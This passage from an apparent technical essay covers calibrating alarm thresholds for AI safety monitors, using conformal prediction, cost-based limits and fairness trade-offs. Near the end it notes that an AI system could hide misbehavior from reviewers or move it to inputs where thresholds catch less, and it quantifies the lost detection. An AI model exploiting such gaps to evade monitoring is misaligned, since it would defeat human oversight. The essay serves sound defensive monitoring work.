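Groups also can't overlap, which is a problem when a task is both a coding task and a long one. An operator could make a separate group for every combination, but ten yes-or-no features would produce up to 1,024 groups. Aldirawi and Guo analyze an alternative in which the operator calibrates each overlapping group and combines the results. For a monitor, this means raising an alarm only if the score exceeds the thresholds of all the groups that the case belongs to. The false-alarm rate in each group is then still at most its target, but it may be well below the target, in which case the monitor catches fewer real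 problems than it could.

### Quantile regression

Difficulty is usually a matter of degree, so an operator may not want the threshold to jump at an arbitrary boundary between easy and hard. Quantile regression makes the threshold a function of the input's features and can use data from inputs with similar features to estimate it.

It relies on the pinball loss, which measures how badly a threshold θ fits a harmless case with score s:

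- (1 − α)(s − θ) if s is at or above θ
- α(θ − s) if s is below θ

With a false-alarm target of 1%, a threshold that is too low for a given case adds 99 times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount. Minimizing the total loss over many cases gives the quantile that the operator wants. For example, with 200 harmless scores and a 5% target, raising the threshold slightly adds 0.05 of the increase to the loss for each score below it and subtracts 0.95 of the increase for each score above it. These changes cancel out when ten scores, or 5%, lie above the threshold. If the operator trains a model to choose the threshold θ from the input's features, minimizing the same loss pushes the model towards the conditional quantile.

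But a trained model makes mistakes, and its predicted quantiles have no guarantee of their own in a finite sample. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, add a conformal step to correct the average error. They use the method to remove doubtful claims from language models' answers. A monitor with positive scores could apply it as follows:

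1. The operator divides the harmless calibration cases into two parts and uses one part to train a model with the pinball loss. For each input x, the model predicts a quantile τ(x). Rubashevskii and colleagues used a small neural network, which received a summary of the prompt in 32 numbers.
2. The operator scores the n cases in the other part and divides each score by its predicted quantile.
3. The operator sorts these ratios and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the limit q.
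4. The monitor raises an alarm on a new case with score s if s/τ(x) exceeds q.

The last step is the same as raising an alarm when s exceeds q × τ(x), so one limit on the ratio sets a conditional threshold on the raw score. If q is 1.05 and the model predicts quantiles of 0.4 for an easy input and 0.8 for a hard one, the thresholds are 0.42 and 0.84. Dividing doesn't work for scores that can be zero or negative, such as those in the running example, but Rubashevskii and colleagues note that one can subtract the predicted quantile instead.

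The guarantee is exact only for the false-alarm rate over all traffic. The ratios from any model that the operator trained on separate data are just another score, so the split conformal argument limits that rate to α. Within a stratum, the rate is only approximately right, and the size of the error depends on the model. If the true quantile for hard inputs is 0.8 but the model predicts 0.6, a limit of q = 1.05 puts the hard threshold at 0.63, which produces too many false alarms. Because q is a single number, it can correct a model that is wrong by the same proportion everywhere, but not one that is accurate on easy inputs and wrong on hard ones. That uneven error is most likely when the model was trained on few hard inputs.

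### Guarantees over a class of reweightings

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, combine the flexibility of quantile regression with exact guarantees. Their starting point is another way of writing the ideal. Let A be 1 if a harmless case triggers an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The false-alarm rate is α for every kind of input x exactly when

E[f(X) × (A − α)] = 0

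for every function f of the input's features (setting aside some technical exceptions). No useful method can achieve this for every f with finite data and no assumptions about the distribution. Gibbs and colleagues therefore ask for it only for the functions in a class that the operator chooses.

When f is never negative, it can be read as a reweighting of the traffic, and the condition means that the false-alarm rate would still be α on the reweighted traffic. For example, an f that is 1 on easy inputs and 3 on hard ones triples the ratio of hard inputs to easy ones. In the running example, this would raise the share of hard inputs from 10% to 25%. The fixed threshold of 2.59 would then produce a false-alarm rate of about 1.8% instead of 1%, while the separate thresholds would stay at 1%. This protection covers only changes in the mix of inputs, and would fail if harmless outputs on hard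 inputs began to score higher.

The threshold comes from a quantile regression fitted to the n calibration cases and the new case together. The threshold function belongs to the same class as the reweightings. The monitor already has the new case's score, so it can include that score directly in the fit. It raises an alarm if the score is above the fitted threshold for that input.

The simplest class contains only constants. The regression then finds one threshold for all n + 1 cases, and the monitor raises an alarm if the new score is in the top α of the combined ranking. This is the split conformal rule, so the fixed threshold is a special case of the method. Its guarantee covers only the traffic as it is, because a constant gives every input the same weight.

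The next step up is to use group indicators, which are 1 for inputs in a group and 0 for all others. If the groups are "easy" and "hard", the regression splits into two separate problems and gives one quantile for each, much like Mondrian calibration. Unlike in Mondrian calibration, the groups may overlap. For example, the fitted threshold might start at 2.3 and rise by 1.0 if the task is hard and by 0.4 if it is long. The false-alarm rate is then at most α among all inputs, among hard tasks and among long tasks. This guarantee does not cover tasks that are both hard and long unless the operator adds them as a separate group.

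The proof uses the same balance as the pinball loss. At the best fit, raising the threshold slightly for hard inputs alone can't reduce the loss. If we ignore cases exactly on the fitted threshold, a share α of the hard cases in the fit must therefore be above it. The fit includes the new case, and exchangeability makes it equally likely to be any of the cases in the fit. So if the new case is hard, it has probability α of being above the threshold. This argument would fail if the operator fitted the regression only to the old cases, because the fit would then treat the new case differently. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, ordinary quantile regression had a noticeably higher error rate than intended when the number of features was 5% to 10% of the number of cases.

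Cases that lie exactly on the fitted threshold make the basic method cautious, because they don't count as alarms. For groups, Gibbs and colleagues show that if scores don't tie, the false-alarm rate in a group lies between α and

α − (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of traffic in the group)

With two groups, 1,000 harmless cases and hard inputs making up 10% of harmless traffic, the gap could be as large as 2 percentage points. With a 1% target, the rate on hard inputs could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1%. With 10,000 cases, it would be between 0.8% and 1%. A randomized version of the method removes the gap. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) prefer this version because it gives exactly the intended error rate for every function in the class. However, it leaves some of a monitor's borderline alarms to chance.

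The operator can also choose a richer class, such as all smooth functions of the features. An unrestricted fit would pass through every calibration score and the new score, whatever its value, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. Gibbs and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty for complicated threshold functions. The penalty moves the error rate away from α by an amount that depends on the reweighting. They show how to estimate this amount, so the operator can report roughly how far the rate is from α for a given kind of traffic.

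Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply the method to something close to a monitor. A language model generates many candidate answers to a prompt, and a verifier scores each one, with higher scores for worse answers. The system keeps the candidates that score below a threshold and aims to keep at least one correct answer with a chosen probability. The threshold depends on features of the prompt, including its difficulty. The fitted threshold also depends on which score is added to the fit, so they set the final threshold at the highest score that doesn't exceed the threshold fitted with it. This gives each prompt a single threshold for all its candidates. In their synthetic test, the threshold was stricter for easy prompts and more lenient for hard ones.

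They also prove that, with enough data, such a threshold can keep fewer candidates on average than a fixed one while being just as likely to keep a correct answer. The proof assumes that correct answers score worse as prompts get harder, and it makes further assumptions about how all candidates' scores change with difficulty. Similarly, in the running example, separate thresholds catch more harm for the same number of false alarms, as long as harm is equally common on easy and hard inputs.

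The error target can vary too. Cherian and colleagues filtered false claims out of medical answers and found that meeting a fixed 90% guarantee often meant removing most of the text. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, almost nothing was left. When they let the guarantee depend on the prompt, the system could keep nearly the whole answer at 63%. The method calibrates these probabilities, so that among similar prompts, answers with a stated probability of 70% to 80% are free of false claims about 70% to 80% of the time. An operator could similarly allow more false alarms on hard inputs than on easy ones, but fewer on hard inputs than a fixed threshold would produce. In the running example, a 3% target on hard inputs would put their threshold at 2.88, and the monitor would catch about 55% of the harmful outputs there instead of 37%.

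## The case for correcting the score and keeping one threshold

A conditional threshold accounts for how unusual a score is for harmless work of the same kind. But an unusual output isn't necessarily harmful, and the operator ultimately wants to know how likely an output is to be harmful. The remaining option is to estimate that probability from the score and the context, and to raise an alarm whenever it exceeds a limit that is the same for all traffic. That limit depends only on how bad a missed harmful output is compared with a false alarm.

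*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows why the raw score may not be enough. COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use, gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10 without considering their gender. In Broward County, Florida, less than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with the same score. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five. A court with one threshold on the raw score could therefore detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. The court could avoid this by first using both score and gender to estimate each defendant's probability of reoffending, then applying one threshold to that probability.

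### A limit set by costs

Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ F / (F + M)

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out the special case in which both errors cost the same and the limit is 50%. For most monitors, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, so the limit is much lower. Suppose each review costs $20 and stopping a harmful output saves $2,000. A false alarm then costs $20, and a miss costs $1,980 because the operator loses $2,000 but saves the $20 review. The limit is 20 / (20 + 1,980), or 1%.

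Such calculations are easy to get wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticizes a well-known credit data set whose cost table assigns a bank a cost of 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for turning away a bad one. The bank has the same money in both cases, so the two entries should be equal. An operator would make a similar mistake by counting the reviewer's time for false alarms but not for correct alarms.

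The limit is the same for every output only if the consequences of right and wrong decisions are the same too. In Elkan's example, a bank must approve or refuse credit card transactions. Refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud is at least 15%, but a $10,000 transaction if the probability is at least 2%. An operator might likewise want a lower limit for an agent that can delete a company's database than for one that drafts emails, because of the higher stakes and not the difficulty of the task.

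An alarm may also come too late to prevent all of the harm. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) includes this in a cost model for business processes, such as a Dutch agency's payment of unemployment benefits. The longer the agency waits to investigate a suspicious claim, the less money it can recover. In the example with $20 reviews, an alarm that prevents only half of the harm saves $1,000 instead of $2,000, so the limit rises from 1% to 2%.

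All of this assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the outputs given a 5% probability of being harmful are harmful. Cruz and Hardt (2023) prove in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that if the probabilities are calibrated within every group, the threshold F / (F + M) minimizes the loss in each group.

Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an algorithm that scores two groups of defendants, in both of which 20% reoffend. It gives members of one group risks of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives everyone in the other a risk of 20%. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated, yet a court that detains defendants above a 30% risk would never detain anyone from the second group. A monitor that can't follow what an agent is doing on hard tasks could have the same problem. If 0.1% of the outputs on those tasks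 are harmful, the monitor could give every output a calibrated probability of 0.1%, and a 1% limit would never trigger an alarm. A more informative score might solve this problem, but a different limit wouldn't, because all the hard outputs have the same score.

### The most harm caught for a given number of false alarms

An operator may find it hard to quantify harm but may know how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. The best rule then has the same form. If the monitor raises an alarm on all outputs in one stratum with scores close to some value s, it catches the harmful ones and produces a false alarm for each harmless one. The number of harmful outputs divided by the number of harmless ones is the odds of harm, which is also the number of harmful outputs caught per false alarm. To catch as many harmful outputs as possible, the operator should start with the combination of score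 and stratum that has the highest odds and continue in descending order until the false alarms reach the total allowed.

Any rule other than a single threshold on the corrected score can be changed to catch more harmful outputs with the same number of false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags a group of easy outputs with one harmful output for every 100 harmless ones, but ignores a group of hard outputs with three for every 100. If it stops flagging 100 harmless easy outputs, it misses one more harmful output. It can then flag 100 harmless hard outputs and catch three more harmful ones.

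This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. No test with the same false-positive rate has a lower false-negative rate than one based on the likelihood ratio (*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, 2025). Here the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed score and stratum if the output is harmful, divided by their probability if it is harmless. *Using biochemical circuits to approximately compute log-likelihood ratio for detecting persistent signals* (2019) shows that a likelihood-ratio rule is also best when the cap applies to the total resources used to respond to alarms, both true and false. A monitor's operator faces such a cap if reviewers have a fixed number of hours. Similarly, Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that each probability threshold a court might use corresponds to one share of defendants detained, so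 the court can choose either number and work out the other.

For an output with score s in a stratum with base rate b, Bayes' rule gives

odds of harm = b / (1 − b) × P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)

where both probabilities (strictly, densities) are those within the stratum. The first factor is the odds before anyone sees the score, and the second is the likelihood ratio of the score. An alarm is worthwhile if the odds are at least F / M, so the likelihood ratio has to be at least

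F(1 − b) / (M·b)

a formula that *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021) gives for systems that recognize people by their voices.

A single limit on the probability of harm therefore corresponds to a raw-score threshold that varies between inputs. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed around 0 and harmful ones around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of a score s is then e^(3s − 4.5). If the limit is 1% and 0.1% of outputs are harmful, the ratio must be at least about 10, which requires a score of at least 2.27. If 1% are harmful, the ratio only has to be 1, and the threshold falls to 1.50. Difficulty can move the raw threshold in either direction, because higher harmless scores on hard inputs tend to raise it and a higher base rate of harm lowers it. Conditional quantiles reflect only the first effect.

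### Two worlds with the same harmless traffic

The running example shows how much this can matter. As before, there are 90,000 harmless outputs on easy inputs, with scores averaging 0, and 10,000 on hard inputs, with scores averaging 1. This time there are 100 harmful outputs, so harm is rarer than in the earlier calculations. Scores again have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and each rule may raise about 1,000 false alarms.

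In World A, harmful outputs score 3 on average whatever the difficulty, and half of them are on hard inputs. This might happen if agents misbehave more often when they are stuck and misbehavior looks equally blatant on any task. In World B, difficulty raises every output's score by one point, harmful or not, and harm is equally common on easy and hard inputs.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
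| Harmful outputs on easy and hard inputs | 50 and 50 | 90 and 10 |
| Average harmful score on easy and hard inputs | 3 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Caught with the fixed threshold (2.59) | about 66 | about 69 |
| Caught with equal false-alarm rates (2.33 and 3.33) | about 56 | about 75 |
| Caught with one limit on the probability of harm | about 66 | about 75 |

In World A, the fixed threshold is almost exactly the best rule. A score at the threshold, 2.59, is about 26 times as common among harmful outputs as among harmless ones when the input is easy, but only about three times as common when it is hard. Harm is nine times as common on hard inputs, which roughly offsets this difference, so the probability of harm at the threshold is about 1.4% on easy inputs and 1.6% on hard ones. The ideal threshold on the raw score is slightly lower for hard inputs (2.56) than for easy ones (2.61). If the operator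 equalized false-alarm rates instead, it would catch 56 harmful outputs rather than 66.

In World B, as in the earlier calculations, a score of 2.59 is much weaker evidence of harm on a hard input than on an easy one. Equal false-alarm rates are optimal here because the score that 1% of a stratum's harmless outputs exceed corresponds to the same probability of harm in both strata.

Losses like the one in World A also occur in real data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared rules that would each detain 30% of the defendants in Broward County. They estimated that released defendants would commit 7% more violent crime under a rule that equalized false-alarm rates between races than under a single risk threshold. This estimate does not show whether minimizing total harm is the right goal.

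Each of the simple rules is best, or nearly best, in one of these worlds, but neither is best in general. Cai and Sun, in *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, studied the same choice in scientific research, where one experiment may test thousands of hypotheses. For example, one study compared brain scans of dyslexic and other children at 15,443 locations. Where there was no real difference between the children, the typical result still varied between the front and the back of the brain. Researchers could pool all the results, or analyze each group of results separately with the same target for the share of reported findings that are false. Cai and Sun prove that it works at least as well to calculate the probability that each finding is false within its own group, then apply one limit to that probability across all groups. In an example with groups of 3,000 and 1,500 cases, all three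 methods kept the share of false findings at 10%, but the single limit missed the fewest real effects.

They also describe an extreme situation in which harmless cases in one group look exactly like harmful cases in the other, and vice versa. Nothing else can work there, because a score is meaningless until one knows the group.

The target in that work is a maximum share of false findings among all findings, which for a monitor means a minimum precision. Heller (2019) notes in *Optimal control of false discovery criteria in the two-group model* that a fixed limit on the probability finds the most real effects when this share is defined as the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings. If it is instead defined as the average share over many batches, the best limit depends on all the results in the batch.

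*Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing* (2017) draws the most direct contrast with conditional thresholds. Its ideal procedure ranks cases by their probability of being false findings, given the context, rather than by their p-values. A p-value is the chance that a harmless case would score at least as high, which is the quantity a conditional quantile controls. Two outputs can have the same p-value and very different probabilities of harm, as in World A.

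### Matching the alarm rate to the base rate

Steland (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification*, uses the base rate in a different way. The aim is for the share of cases flagged in each context z to equal π(z), the share that really are positive there. Steland first standardizes the score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If Ψ(u) is the share of standardized scores at or below u, the threshold is

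Ψ⁻¹(1 − π(z))

which is the score that a share π(z) of cases exceed. For scores that follow a bell curve, the threshold is 2.33 where 1% of cases are harmful and 1.28 where 10% are. To estimate π(z), Steland takes the labelled cases whose context is close to z and calculates the share that are positive.

The formula assumes that the standardized score is independent of the context, so only the base rate changes. The running example violates this assumption because scores are higher on hard inputs. Steland notes that one can replace Ψ with a separate distribution for each context if those distributions are known.

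Steland tested the method on 9,860 home-equity credit lines, using the borrower's credit score as the score and the size of the loan as the context. The best fixed threshold, a credit score of 712, was right 70.9% of the time about whether a borrower would fall seriously behind on payments. A threshold that varied with the size of the loan raised this to 72.3%, or 72.2% on data held out for testing. A transformer network with the same two inputs reached 71.5%. The gain is modest, and 52% of the borrowers in this data set fell seriously behind. An operator looking for one harmful output in a thousand would have far less information about how the base rate varies.

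Thresholds that match the base rate can also catch less harm and cost more than thresholds that raise more alarms. In World B, where 0.1% of outputs are harmful, the version with separate distributions would set the thresholds at about 3.24 and 4.24. The monitor would raise only about 100 alarms, catching 40 harmful outputs and missing 60. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, as in the example with $20 reviews, this costs about 70% more than catching 75 harmful outputs with 1,000 false alarms. Steland's rule suits a lender who wants its refusals to mirror the true pattern of defaults, but a safety monitor usually has to raise many more alarms than there are harmful outputs.

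### Rare labels and unknown base rates

The main objection to correcting the score is that operators don't have the data to do it. They need the base rate of harm and the distribution of harmful scores in each stratum, and they can't learn either from harmless traffic. For example, Worlds A and B have identical harmless traffic, but the best threshold for hard inputs is 2.56 in one and 3.33 in the other.

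Labels can settle the question, but when harm is rare, reviewers have to check many outputs to get a precise estimate. If one hard output in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who checks 3,000 of them at random will find about three. A count of three is compatible with a true rate between about 0.02% and 0.3%. Deliberate misbehavior by an AI system is even harder to count, because the system may hide it from reviewers too.

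Context can't replace labels, because similar shifts in inputs can accompany opposite changes in a model's error rate. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies how to notice that a deployed model has become less reliable when inputs are free to observe but labels are not. In one test, a model that predicted incomes in California was applied to Washington, DC, and South Dakota, where the inputs had shifted by similar amounts. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore uses changes in the inputs only to decide when to request more labels, and raises alarms based on the labels alone. A monitor's operator with a limited reviewing budget could likewise check more outputs in unfamiliar contexts. However, Cao found that harmless shifts could trigger requests for nearly every label.

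Staged examples of harm can supply some of the missing information. Elkan shows how to convert a probability that is correct at one base rate into one that is correct at another. In terms of odds, this means dividing by the old base-rate odds and multiplying by the new ones. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmless outputs and staged misbehavior, and the classifier gives an output a 95% probability of harm, or odds of 19 to 1. If only 0.1% of real outputs are harmful, the corrected probability is about 1.9%, and if 0.01% are, it is about 0.2%. A monitor with a 1% threshold would raise an alarm in the first case but not in the second. The conversion assumes that real harmful outputs look like the staged ones, which is doubtful for a system that is trying to avoid detection.

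An operator with a fixed number of false alarms doesn't need to know the overall base rate of harm, because multiplying the odds of harm by the same factor everywhere doesn't change their order. The operator only needs to know how much more common harm is on hard inputs than on easy ones, and how harmful outputs score. A rough guess may be enough. In the running example, thresholds of 2.42 for easy inputs and 2.88 for hard ones also give about 1,000 false alarms. They catch about 63 harmful outputs in World A, where the maximum is 66, and about 73 in World B, where it is 75. An operator who doesn't know which world is real would lose little with this compromise.

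Bad estimates also don't have to increase false alarms. Split conformal calibration on separate, exchangeable harmless cases keeps the overall false alarm rate within its target for any score, so bad estimates reduce only the amount of harm caught.

Cai and Sun estimate the share of real effects in each group from unlabelled data, by comparing the results with those expected if there were no effects. This works best when effects are common, and they made up 10% and 20% of the two groups in the example above. In World B, about 1,075 outputs would exceed the separate thresholds, compared with 1,000 if there were no harm. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.075% instead of 1%, harmless outputs alone would produce the same count.

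None of these replies fully deals with a system that chooses when to misbehave. Its base rates aren't fixed, because it could move its misbehavior to the inputs where the monitor is least likely to catch it. If the thresholds in World A were set to give equal false-alarm rates and the system misbehaved only on hard inputs, the monitor would catch 37 of its 100 harmful outputs instead of 56. An operator could guard against this by choosing thresholds that catch the same share of harmful outputs in every stratum, as the fixed threshold does in World A and the separate thresholds do in World B. The operator wouldn't need base rates to do this, but would still need to know how harmful outputs score on hard and easy inputs.

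## Which error rates should be equal across traffic

An operator could treat all traffic alike by catching the same share of harmful outputs on every kind of task. It could instead equalize the false-alarm rate, the precision, or the expected loss from a borderline case. Each choice protects different people, and the choices can require different thresholds on hard inputs.

### Four candidates

Users with harmless tasks care about the false-alarm rate, which is their chance of being interrupted unnecessarily. People whom a harmful output would hurt, such as customers whose records an agent might delete, care about the miss rate. Reviewers with limited time care about precision. If nearly all the alarms on hard inputs are false, reviewers may start dismissing those alarms without looking.

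The operator bears the losses from both reviews and harm, so it cares most about the marginal case, an output whose score is exactly at the threshold. As in the previous section, raising an alarm and staying silent should have the same expected loss for this output. If the losses from a false alarm and a miss don't vary between strata, the probability that a marginal output is harmful should also be the same in every stratum.

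The table applies each criterion to World A from the previous section, where harmful outputs score 3 on average regardless of difficulty and half of them are on hard inputs. The thresholds in each row allow about 1,000 false alarms. Each cell shows the figure for easy inputs first, then hard inputs.

| What the operator equalizes | Thresholds | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision | Chance of harm at the threshold |
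|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 2.33, 3.33 | 1%, 1% | 25%, 63% | 4%, 16% | 0.7%, 7% |
| Miss rate | 2.59, 2.59 | 0.5%, 5.6% | 34%, 34% | 7%, 5.5% | 1.4%, 1.6% |
| Precision | 2.53, 2.66 | 0.6%, 4.8% | 32%, 37% | 6.2%, 6.2% | 1.2%, 1.8% |
| Cost of the marginal case | 2.61, 2.56 | 0.5%, 5.9% | 35%, 33% | 7.4%, 5.3% | 1.5%, 1.5% |

Equalizing miss rates gives a single fixed threshold, because harmful outputs score the same on easy and hard inputs. Equalizing false-alarm rates instead raises the threshold for hard inputs from 2.59 to 3.33, which increases the miss rate on those inputs from about 34% to 63%. Reviewers then check outputs on easy inputs that have a 0.7% chance of being harmful, while the monitor does not flag outputs on hard inputs that have up to a 7% chance.

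Equalizing precision and equalizing marginal cost move the threshold for hard inputs in opposite directions. Precision is an average over all alarms, including those with very high scores that are clearly worth reviewing. In World A, high scores are stronger evidence of harm on easy inputs than on hard ones, so precision is higher on easy inputs even when borderline cases are equally risky. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this the problem of infra-marginality. An operator who sees lower precision on hard inputs might conclude that the threshold for those inputs is too low, when it should be slightly lower.

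The four criteria can all be met in World B, where difficulty raises all scores by one point and harm is equally common on easy and hard inputs. With thresholds of 2.33 for easy inputs and 3.33 for hard ones, both groups have a false-alarm rate of 1%, a miss rate of 25% and precision of about 7%. The criteria would conflict more than in World A if harmful outputs scored lower on hard inputs than on easy ones, perhaps because misbehavior is harder to spot in complicated work. Equal miss rates would then require a lower threshold on hard inputs, while equal false-alarm rates would still require a higher one.

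### Why a monitor can't equalize all three rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that links the three error measures to the base rate. With b, f and d for the base rate, false-alarm rate and detection rate, as before, and v for precision, it is

f = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × d

This is the earlier formula for precision, rearranged. In World A, the odds b/(1 − b) are nine times as high on hard inputs as on easy ones. If precision and the miss rate are the same on both, the false-alarm rate must be nine times as high on hard inputs. If the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are the same on both, the odds that an alarm is correct must be nine times as high on hard inputs.

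A perfect monitor equalizes all three rates even when the base rates differ, because it has no false alarms, no misses and 100% precision everywhere. A monitor that makes mistakes can equalize them only if the base rates are equal, apart from trivial cases such as a monitor that catches nothing.

Equal base rates aren't sufficient either, because the monitor also has to distinguish harmful from harmless outputs equally well in each stratum. In World A, the average harmful score is three standard deviations above the average harmless score on easy inputs but only two on hard inputs. No pair of useful thresholds can therefore equalize even the two error rates, whatever the base rates.

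Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about probabilities before anyone applies a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The probabilities are calibrated within each group.
- Harmless cases have the same average score in each group.
- Harmful cases have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. A short argument shows why. Let N be the average score of harmless cases and H the average score of harmful ones. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate b, so

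b = b·H + (1 − b)·N

Rearranging gives b(1 − H) = (1 − b)N. If two groups have different base rates but the same N and H, the equation can hold in both only if N is 0 and H is 1, which means prediction is perfect.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions can't all nearly hold either, unless prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. But they measure closeness by subtraction, and harm in a monitor's traffic is usually rare, so base rates that differ by a large factor can still count as nearly equal. In World A the base rates are about 0.06% and 0.5%, less than half a percentage point apart. A useless monitor that gave every output its stratum's base rate as a score would come within half a percentage point of satisfying all three conditions. Chouldechova's identity is more informative for monitors because it depends on the ratio of the odds, which is nine in World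 A.

These results don't rule out every combination. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that a calibrated score with one cutoff can sometimes produce equal false-alarm rates and equal miss rates, even when base rates differ. For a monitor, this requires that in every stratum, the harmful share of flagged outputs be at least the cutoff and the harmful share of unflagged outputs be below it. Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the COMPAS risk scores and eliminated the differences in error rates between groups while keeping the scores calibrated.

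The same is possible in World A with a 1% cutoff. Suppose the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 37% on both easy and hard inputs. About 2% of flagged easy outputs and 16% of flagged hard outputs are harmful, compared with well below 1% of unflagged outputs in each group. If the operator uses these four percentages as the scores, the scores are calibrated.

However, the monitor catches only 37 of the 100 harmful outputs, compared with 66 under the best rule with the same number of false alarms. To match its error rates on hard inputs, it has to perform much worse on easy inputs than it could. Precision still differs between easy and hard inputs, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

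### The debate over COMPAS

Researchers have already debated these choices for risk scores used in courts. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the COMPAS score had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races. Chouldechova's identity shows how both claims could be true. In these data 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

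Hardt, Price and Srebro argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) for equalizing error rates across groups. Their stricter criterion, equalized odds, requires every group to have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate. Their weaker criterion, equal opportunity, applies only to people who deserve the favorable outcome. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The equivalent for a monitor is an equal false-alarm rate across types of traffic, so that harmless outputs are equally likely to pass.

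An operator can meet the weaker criterion with a separate threshold for each group. Equalized odds may also require randomization, such as flagging a random share of the scores between two thresholds. The group for which the score is least accurate then limits the best achievable performance. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from that group to the decision maker, who has a reason to collect better data about the group.

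Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend a single threshold on the estimated risk, but acknowledge that it produces large disparities. In Broward County, a threshold that detained 30% of defendants would have detained 32% of the black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, but only 14% of the white ones. If these rates had been equalized, 14% of the people detained would have been low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. They also show that a single threshold can produce unequal false-alarm rates when two groups have the same average risk, if one group has more people at the high-risk end.

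Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that unequal false-alarm rates aren't unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two discussion sections. The stronger section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while the weaker one has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the stronger section and 20 in the weaker one, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. Two of the 20 A papers in the stronger section (10%) therefore wrongly get a B, compared with four of the 10 in the weaker section (40%).

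According to Long, a student in the weaker section has no reason to wish to be in the other one, despite being four times as likely to get the wrong grade, because the same paper would have received the same grade there. Equalizing the rates would mean raising grades in one section or lowering them in the other for reasons unrelated to the papers.

Long's argument assumes that a grade of B is equally reliable in both sections, which corresponds to a calibrated score, but a raw monitor score may not be calibrated. In World B, an output at the fixed threshold of 2.59 has about a 2.6% chance of being harmful if the input is easy, but only 0.13% if it is hard. A user with a hard task could reasonably object that the monitor interrupts them on much weaker evidence. In World A the chances are 1.4% and 1.6%, so the same user would have little reason to object, even though their false-alarm rate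 is 5.6% in both worlds. Long would presumably accept the objection in World B, since he regards miscalibration as unfair.

Statistics alone can't always show whether a score is fair. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with the same joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the best score combines direct evidence about a person with a marker of group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only a feature that directly affects the outcome, such as income. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but no test based only on scores, groups and outcomes could distinguish them. Similarly, it might be impossible to tell from a monitor's logs whether hard tasks score higher because agents take riskier actions on them or because the monitor treats difficulty itself as a sign of harm.

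### When the strata are kinds of task

Fairness is owed to users rather than to coding tasks, and the same user may submit easy and hard tasks within an hour, so a higher false-alarm rate on hard tasks needn't disadvantage anyone in particular. Long's example therefore fits difficulty better than race, which weakens the case for equal false-alarm rates as an end in itself.

The number of false alarms can still matter because, as Long accepts, each one may do more damage when there are many. With the fixed threshold, someone who submits 20 harmless hard tasks a day gets about one false alarm a day, while someone who submits 20 easy ones gets one every ten days. If daily interruptions drive people to switch the monitor off, each false alarm does more damage on hard tasks, and the best threshold for those tasks is higher. The operator can measure this damage and include it in the calculation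 without requiring the rates to be equal.

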